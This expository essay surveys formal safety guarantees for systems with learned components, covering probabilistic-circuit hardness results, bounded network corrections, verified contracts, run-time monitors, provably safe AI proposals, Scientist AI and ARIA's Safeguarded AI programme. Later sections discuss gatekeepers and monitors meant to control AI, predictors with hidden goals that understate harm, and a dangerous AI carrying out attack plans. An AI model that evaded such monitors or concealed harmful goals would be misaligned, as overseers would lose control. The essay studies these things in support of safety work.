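Any distribution over yes-or-no variables has a circuit, because a sum node can have one child for every outcome. With n variables that node may need 2ⁿ children, so the question is how large the circuit must be. In *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, de Colnet and Mengel (2021) prove exponential gaps in size between classes of circuits, without relying on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. For example, requiring determinism can make the smallest circuit for a function exponentially larger. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Martens and Medabalimi that some distributions that are tractable in other ways need exponentially large circuits if the circuits must be smooth and decomposable.

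Allowing a small error doesn't help in general. Leland and Choi (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that finding an approximation with fast marginals is NP-hard, even if its total variation distance from the target may be almost 1/4. The proof turns a logical formula f into a distribution that is uniform over two groups of outcomes:

- a variable Y is true and the other variables satisfy f;
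- Y is false and all the other variables are true, which is a single outcome.

Y is never true if f has no solution, and is true with probability at least 1/2 if f has at least one. An approximation within 1/4 of the true probability is below 1/4 in the first case and above it in the second, so one fast marginal computation would determine whether f has a solution. The argument applies to every model with fast marginals, including any future alternative to circuits.

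Even a good approximation may be too crude for rare events. A circuit within 0.02 of the braking program's distribution could put the hazard's probability anywhere from 0.003 to 0.043, which doesn't settle whether that probability is below the limit of 0.03. Leland and Choi show that for any fixed distance, the relative error on some events can be arbitrarily large.

These are worst cases, like the hardness results for ReLU networks. In practice, the difficulty appears earlier with a circuit, because one that is too small fits the data badly and a test on held-out data shows it. A network may fit well and only later prove impossible to analyse.

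### Regions that aren't boxes

Many safety limits aren't box-shaped. Suppose the hazard is that reaction distance plus braking distance exceeds 4. The boundary is a slanted line, so no single set of ranges for the leaves describes the unsafe region. Covering the region with boxes still gives bounds, as it does for a network, but has the same problem in high dimensions.

An exact answer can be hard to compute even for a very simple circuit. For example, a single product node can describe fifty independent faults, each of which occurs with probability one half and adds a known delay. But computing the exact probability that the total delay exceeds a limit is #P-hard in general.

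A controller that is itself a network causes the same problem. If a circuit replaced the image generator in the taxiing proofs, a ReLU network would still determine the shape of the set of inputs on which the controller steers off the runway. Marzari and colleagues' hardness result already applies to independent, uniformly distributed inputs, which a circuit can represent with one product node. A circuit does help once bound propagation has certified a box as safe, because it gives the box's exact probability even when the variables depend on each other in complicated ways.

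### When a network supplies part of the circuit

One response to the poor fit on images and text is to combine circuits with networks. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) gives the condition for exact answers: the circuit must be smooth and decomposable, and every leaf must be easy to integrate. How much exactness survives therefore depends on where the network goes:

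| Role of the network | What stays exact |
|---|---|
| Teacher during training only | Everything |
| Computes the weights from a context that is always observed | Every query about the circuit's own variables, for that context |
| Supplies a leaf for a group of variables | Queries that sum out the whole group, or fix all of it if the network's density is exact |
| Computes the weights from variables inside the circuit | In general nothing |

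The approach in the last row can fail badly, because its probabilities may not sum to 1. Suppose a network in the ice circuit put all the weight on component A when the road is icy and on B when it isn't. The probability of ice would be 0.8 and the probability of no ice 0.9, for a total of 1.7. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) studies a related design that picks components by the region of space an input falls in. It stresses that exact answers need constraints that fit how the circuit factorises.

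Most of the recent work with language models uses the approach in the second row. A diffusion language model fills in several missing words at once, and often treats them as independent given the rest of the text. If a gap could be either "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, the model produces "San Angeles" a quarter of the time. A sum node with two components avoids this mistake. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds circuits to such a model for this purpose. For a given text, the probability of the second word given the first is then exact. But the network computes new circuit weights for each text, so proving a claim about all texts would still require a bound on the network.

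A circuit can also be the guide. *Approximate Bayesian Inference via Bitstring Representations* (2025) writes each latent number in binary and uses a deterministic, tree-shaped circuit with a branch for each bit. Such a guide isn't limited to a bell curve, so it could follow the creases in the braking program's posterior. Adding up the probabilities of the branches with z above 2 would give the guide's exact probability for the hazard, but we still wouldn't know how far the guide is from the true posterior.

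### Circuits inside programs

Because one can sample from a circuit and score outcomes with it, a circuit fits into a program wherever a network would. Suppose a larger program contains the ice circuit, and a camera network reports that the current image is five times as likely on an icy road as on a dry one. We multiply the "icy" value of each leaf for I by 5 and leave the "dry" value alone. The leaf in component A becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 = 4.2, and the leaf in B becomes 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Then

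P(L | image) = (0.3 × 4.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1.4 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 4.2 + 0.7 × 1.4) = 0.416

The inference is exact, given the network's factor of 5. It would stay exact with a hundred variables, as long as each network's output depended on only one of them. If the image depended on all hundred, the program might have to run the network for each of 10³⁰ outcomes.

SPPL, the language from Saad and colleagues that restricts what programmers can write, turns a whole program into an extended circuit. These circuits can mix discrete and continuous variables, transform numbers, and condition on logical formulas. If a programmer writes the stopping distance as three linear pieces, SPPL can convert "d exceeds 4" into "z exceeds 2" and compute its probability exactly, giving 0.0228.

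The language can't express the braking program's sensor line, but a programmer can approximate it by dividing z into intervals and fixing the sensor's mean at the middle value of d in each one. After a reading of 3.5, the computed hazard is 0.038 with intervals of width 0.5 and 0.043 with intervals of width 0.25. Both answers are exact for the simplified programs. For the original program, whose true figure is 0.045, they are good approximations without any guarantee, and both happen to be too low.

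Leland and Choi consider a more general version of this plan, in which software approximately translates a program into a circuit and then runs exact inference on the circuit. A proven bound on the total variation distance between the program's distribution and the circuit's would also bound the error in every event's probability by the same amount. But they prove that for some programs, no fast method can find such a circuit unless P = NP.

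### Exact answers and unfamiliar data

Suppose the ice circuit was trained on drives from a mild winter, and component A ended up with weight 0.05 instead of 0.3. The circuit would put the probability of a long stop at 0.083 instead of 0.245, and the probability of a long stop on ice at 0.243 instead of 0.553. All four numbers are computed exactly, but 0.083 and 0.243 are wrong about the roads. Exact inference removes errors in computing an answer from the model, but it doesn't correct errors in the model itself.

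A probabilistic circuit can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs even though its probabilities are exact. People had assumed that this exactness would help circuits cope with such inputs better than networks do. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*. They trained a circuit to classify photographs of house numbers and used the uncertainty of its answers to flag unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of new house numbers, the circuit flagged only 24% of photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches.

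Bayes' rule helps explain how this can happen. The circuit computes the image's density under each digit, then normalises the results. A bedroom may have a density of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ under "3" and 10⁻⁹⁰⁵ under every other digit. Both are tiny, but after normalisation "3" gets more than 99.99% of the probability. Rejecting low-density images isn't a reliable fix, since flows with exact densities also failed at that.

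Ventola and colleagues' remedy, tractable dropout inference, imagines deleting each branch of each sum node at random with a small probability. It then computes how much the output would vary. Networks need many random runs for this, but in a circuit formulas carry the means and variances from the leaves to the top in a single pass. The next table gives the share of unfamiliar images flagged, averaged over all thresholds, for two sets of everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and CINIC) and for LSUN:

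| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Circuit with dropout formulas | 65% | 66% | 82% |
| Simple network | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| Simple network, 100 random runs | 81% | 96% | 81% |
| Convolutional network | 17% | 16% | 3% |
| Convolutional network, 100 random runs | 43% | 93% | 30% |

The plain circuit did worse than one ordinary network and better than the other, so exact inference gave it no clear advantage. The formulas more than doubled its score. At a moderate threshold, the improved circuit missed 10% of the LSUN images and rejected 13% of the house numbers.

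It is also unclear what the computed variance measures. In the ice circuit, a deletion probability of 0.1 gives P(L) a standard deviation of

√( 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.21² + 0.035²) ) = 0.064

where 0.21 and 0.035 are the contributions of the two components. Someone has to choose the 0.1, and the rest of the formula uses only the circuit's weights and leaves. The result would be 0.064 whether those weights came from a hundred drives or a million.

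## Can a partly learned model support a formal safety argument?

A partly learned model can support a formal safety argument if something simpler than the network limits the damage the network's errors can do. Even then, the proof covers only part of the risk, because the model may differ from the real world.

### Adding up the risk

For any harmful event,

real probability ≤ certified probability in the model + model gap

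The model gap is the difference between an event's probability in the world and its probability in the model. It has to be small only for the events in the specification. For instance, the braking program could be badly wrong about mild roads as long as it gave the right probability for stopping distances above 4.

With a limit of 0.03 and a hazard of 0.0228, the program leaves room for a gap of 0.0072. The cruder proof with eighty interval boxes only certifies that the hazard is at most 0.029, which leaves 0.001. If the engineer uses the exact figure and the only possible error is in the standard deviation of slipperiness, the limit still holds as long as the true standard deviation is at most 1.06, compared with the program's 1. About 340 road measurements could confirm that with 95% confidence, if slipperiness follows a bell curve.

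Very low probability limits are much harder to meet. If the limit is one in a million and the program certifies a probability of half that, a standard deviation just 3% larger than assumed would double the probability and bring it to the limit. The calculation also relies on the bell curve being accurate almost five standard deviations from its centre, where there are hardly any data. More computation can tighten the certified probability but can't reduce the gap between the model and the real system.

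Testing the whole system directly is no easier. Ruling out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence takes N independent trials without a failure, where (1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05. For a rate of one in a million, N is about three million. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. At one braking test every five minutes, day and night, three million tests take 28 years, and retraining the network would arguably mean starting again.

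If those tests could be run, they would establish safety without a model. A model is therefore useful only if smaller experiments or physical arguments can limit the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of fault trees, which combine the failure rates of separate components. If a car has two independent braking systems and each fails at most once in 1,000 uses, both fail together at most once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each system are enough to support these rates. But if ice disables both systems once in 10,000 drives, the real rate is at least a hundred times higher than the calculated one. Testing for such shared causes would again require the three million trials, so the case for independence has to come mostly from engineering.

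The allowed error per step shrinks further as the number of time steps grows. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, ε must be about one in a billion to keep the gap below one in a million over 1,000 steps.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples in the last column apply their scale to models from earlier sections and a few others:

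| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | A driving network that engineers only test |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The generator of runway images |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people can compare with models from science | A learner that samples probabilistic programs |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | A traffic program that experts have read line by line |
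| 4 | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws | A limit on stopping distance derived from mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the rule holds in every possible world | A text filter that deletes every long word |

At level 2, an engineer could check how much probability the learner assigns to black ice on very slippery roads. A probability of zero would be a warning, but the test works only for theories that somebody has already thought of.

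Dalrymple and colleagues place a probabilistic program written by a language model at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They place hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous because few of these models come with a proof that they follow from physics.

One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors more rigorously than it models the people around it. A deep probabilistic program usually does too. Experts can audit its hand-written lines to level 3, but they can't interpret the weights, so the network stays at level 1 unless the program or a proof restricts what it can do. The next four designs differ in how they restrict the network and in what someone still has to trust.

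### A network that only proposes

A network can propose candidates while a simple program determines whether to use them. Importance weighting treats a guide this way. Certificate search does the same, using a solver to check the function the network proposes as a certificate.

The same division works while a car is driving. Suppose a network proposes a speed, and a short program accepts it only if the car could stop within the clear road ahead. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ set to 0.3, the car needs 38 metres to stop from 15 metres per second and 68 metres from 20. If 50 metres are clear, the program accepts a proposal of 15 metres per second. It rejects a proposal of 20, and the car falls back to a slow default speed.

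A badly trained network makes this car slower, but it can't make the check accept an unsafe speed. The engineer still has to trust the formula, the friction value, the default speed and the measurement of the clear distance. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, stopping from 15 metres per second takes 115 metres, so the check, which assumes more friction, would accept a dangerous speed. And if a neural network measures the clear distance from camera images, the safety argument depends on a network again.

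### A bounded correction

A network can also adjust a hand-written formula by a limited amount:

```
d = 2 + z + clip(network(z), -0.3, 0.3)
```

The clip replaces any network output above 0.3 with 0.3 and any below −0.3 with −0.3. The stopping distance can then exceed 4 only if z exceeds 1.7, which has probability 0.045. It must exceed 4 if z exceeds 2.3, which has probability 0.011. These bounds hold for any weights, so nobody has to verify the network, and the bounds stay valid after retraining.

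The upper bound is too high for the limit of 0.03. A clip of ±0.1 would lower it to 0.029 but leave the network less room to improve the formula. The clip can be looser at or below z = 1, where the formula gives at most 3, so even a correction of ±1 can't push the distance above 4. A program with a clip of ±1 there and ±0.1 above z = 1 still has a hazard of at most 0.029. It can reproduce the original network exactly for every z above −2, which covers all but the 2.3% of roads with the best grip.

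This design makes the main assumption about the world easy to read. Real stopping distances must stay within 0.1 of 2 + z on roads where z is above 1, and must never exceed 4 on other roads. If they do, and the prior for z is right, the bound applies to them too. A test engineer can try to refute the assumption about distances with a few hundred well-chosen stops. The road on which the distance is 1 + 2z would refute it, since at z = 1.5 the real distance is 0.5 above the formula.

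### A contract for the network

When a network has to do more than make a small correction, engineers can prove that it meets a contract, and then prove that any controller meeting the contract keeps the system safe. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues do this with a language called Vehicle in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). An engineer writes the contract once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for a network verifier, and a statement for a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof.

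Their running example is a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step, a network receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in velocity. The contract applies when both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25:

| network output + 2 × current reading − previous reading | < 1.25

If the current reading is 1 and the previous one 0.5, the output must lie between −2.75 and −0.25, which pushes the car back towards the centre line.

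The proof for the whole system then takes only a few lines of algebra. When the network meets the contract, the old position and velocity cancel out of the equations of motion. What remains is the change in wind, the error in the previous reading, twice the error in the current reading, and the contract's tolerance. The car's distance from the centre line at the next step is therefore less than

1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3

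The next reading is below 3.25, so the contract applies again, and the same argument covers every later step. By contrast, bound propagation through the whole system typically covers at most a few hundred steps, according to Daggitt and colleagues.

An earlier version of Vehicle could export contracts only to the proof assistant Agda. The 2026 version also supports Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind result in all four. They then verified a more realistic controller that chooses drug doses from a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Its contract requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceed a safe level. With the constants in their Rocq file, each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration.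 If the concentration is 20 and the limit is 30, the largest acceptable dose is about 240 units. The network verifier Marabou proved the contract, and about 1,200 lines of Rocq extend it to every later moment and any number of doses.

The Rocq proof takes the contract as an axiom, so Rocq doesn't check Marabou's result. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust Vehicle and the network verifier, and they hope to import proofs that the proof assistant can check. Such checks matter because verifiers gave faulty answers in the 2026 verification competition.

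The world model is also simple. It treats the body as a single container of blood and requires doses to be far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. In the crosswind example, "never" holds only if the wind changes by at most 1 per step. If the wind exceeds that limit in one step out of a million, and each step takes a second, the assumption fails in about 0.4% of hour-long drives. One strong gust might do no harm, but the theorem no longer covers that drive.

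### A learned model with a monitor

The remaining design leaves the world model fully learned and adds a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong. The relevant part of the model gap is the probability that the model fails and the monitor misses it. If the model is badly wrong on one drive in 1,000 and the monitor catches 99% of those cases, the failure goes undetected on one drive in 100,000.

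Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of failures requires testing it on about 300 failures without a single miss, and those failures have to resemble the ones that will occur on real roads. The slippery zone that barely changed UNISafe's uncertainty score shows how hard it is to choose such a test set. The car also needs a backup controller that works when the model fails.

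| Design | What someone must trust | What a badly trained network does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a checker | The checker, its world model and the default action | Causes more rejections |
| Bounded correction | The formula, to within the clip | Makes predictions worse, within the clip |
| Proved contract | The verifier, Vehicle and the world model | Fails the check before anyone uses it |
| Learned model with a monitor | The monitor, the backup and the model whenever the monitor is silent | Can cause harm that nobody detects |

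### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to extend the division between proposals and checks to powerful AI in general. Neural networks would discover algorithms and find proofs, but the software that runs would generally be ordinary code with a proof of its safety, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inside of a language model too messy to verify. Secure hardware would run only code with such a proof. The two argue that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation.

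Their examples vary widely in how much of the world they involve. The rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials is mostly about software. They also want machines that make DNA to operate only with a proof of safety, and molecular design software to reject any molecule that isn't provably safe for humans. Proving a molecule safe would require a model of human biology.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that the physical systems involved in the worst AI threats are too complex for strong guarantees. In the sum above, the certified probability might be tiny while the model gap stays large and unknown.

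Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to this kind of objection. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where knowledge is poor. Second, any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

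The point about explicit assumptions seems right, and the bounded correction is a good example of its value. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. An attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan to work, and even an attack that succeeds half the time would be a catastrophe. A safety proof has to cover every plan, so a model that is right half the time is worthless for it. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, where nobody could audit it.

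Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This is encouraging, but much of that theory concerned how real materials and structures behave, so the precedent supports reducing the model gap through experiments and physics at least as much as it supports formal proof.

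### A guarantee about the predictor, not the world

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defends a design in which a learned system also does the checking. The proposed predictor, Scientist AI, estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset, which separates facts such as measurements from claims, so that "someone wrote that the road is safe" doesn't count as proof that it is. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers.

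Before releasing an answer, the system asks the predictor how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The danger is that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

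Nobody has measured C or R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious disaster would take many false reassurances that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours predictors that cause harm. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the case for safety depends on these arguments, which are plausible but hard to test. For example, almost no untrained network scores as well as a trained one, so researchers can't estimate R at that level of performance by sampling untrained networks.

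The theorem also does not close the model gap, because it defines danger by the probabilities in the posterior rather than those in the world. A predictor that has never seen data about ice could wrongly rate an icy road as safe, even with no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues' result addresses hidden goals and explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. The accuracy of the world model is a separate problem, and a system that people rely on would need solutions to both.

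### ARIA moves towards software

The Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that AI could run parts of the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. Ammann writes in the May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme cancelled its machine learning strand and moved that strand's £18 million into tools for modelling and verification.

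The ARIA programme's applications now start with cybersecurity, and a planned second round of funding for physical applications won't go ahead. According to the programme's web page, events have disproved an earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director from Dalrymple, who remains a technical adviser. ARIA still funds some work on networks, including a project on verified machine learning led by Robert Atkey and Komendantskaya, one of Vehicle's developers. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

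ARIA explains the move by urgency and opportunity, but the sum of the two risks also supports it. A program's text almost completely describes what a computer will do, so the model gap is much smaller for software than for roads or patients. The gap isn't zero, since hardware can fail and attackers can exploit what the model leaves out. As evidence that such guarantees hold up in practice, Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter.

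The programme still aims to work on physical systems. Ammann describes a later goal of certifying a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller as one unit, which would combine several of the designs above.

### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

Writing proofs used to be one of the biggest obstacles to formal safety arguments, but AI is changing this. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. By 2022, according to Tegmark and Omohundro, AI could prove 82.6% of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, up from 56.5% two years earlier. Ammann writes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the software's size, and expects AI tools to change that too. It should therefore take much less work to write proofs like the 1,200 lines of Rocq for the drug controller, to search for certificates, and to prove that a verifier's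 own code is correct.

The hardness results for networks still apply even with better proof-writing. If a network's safety depends on billions of linear pieces with no common pattern, a short proof may not exist. AI can help by designing networks that are easier to verify or choosing a contract that is easier to prove.

Specifications are also difficult. Suppose an AI proves that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover longer inputs, or wrong answers that don't cause a crash, but a software engineer can at least state those requirements precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts. They allow specifications in which networks recognise concepts that are hard to define, but then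 the rule's meaning depends on weights that nobody can interpret.

The gap between the model and the real system also remains. A proof can't measure the friction of a road or show that two braking systems fail independently. AI may help design better experiments, but somebody still has to run them, and using AI to write the proofs doesn't change the number of trials needed to rule out a rare failure.

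Auditing may become the main bottleneck. AI can now write world models and specifications much faster than people can read them, and a program nobody has read doesn't reach level 3, however good it is. Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The programme spends some of its money on tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.
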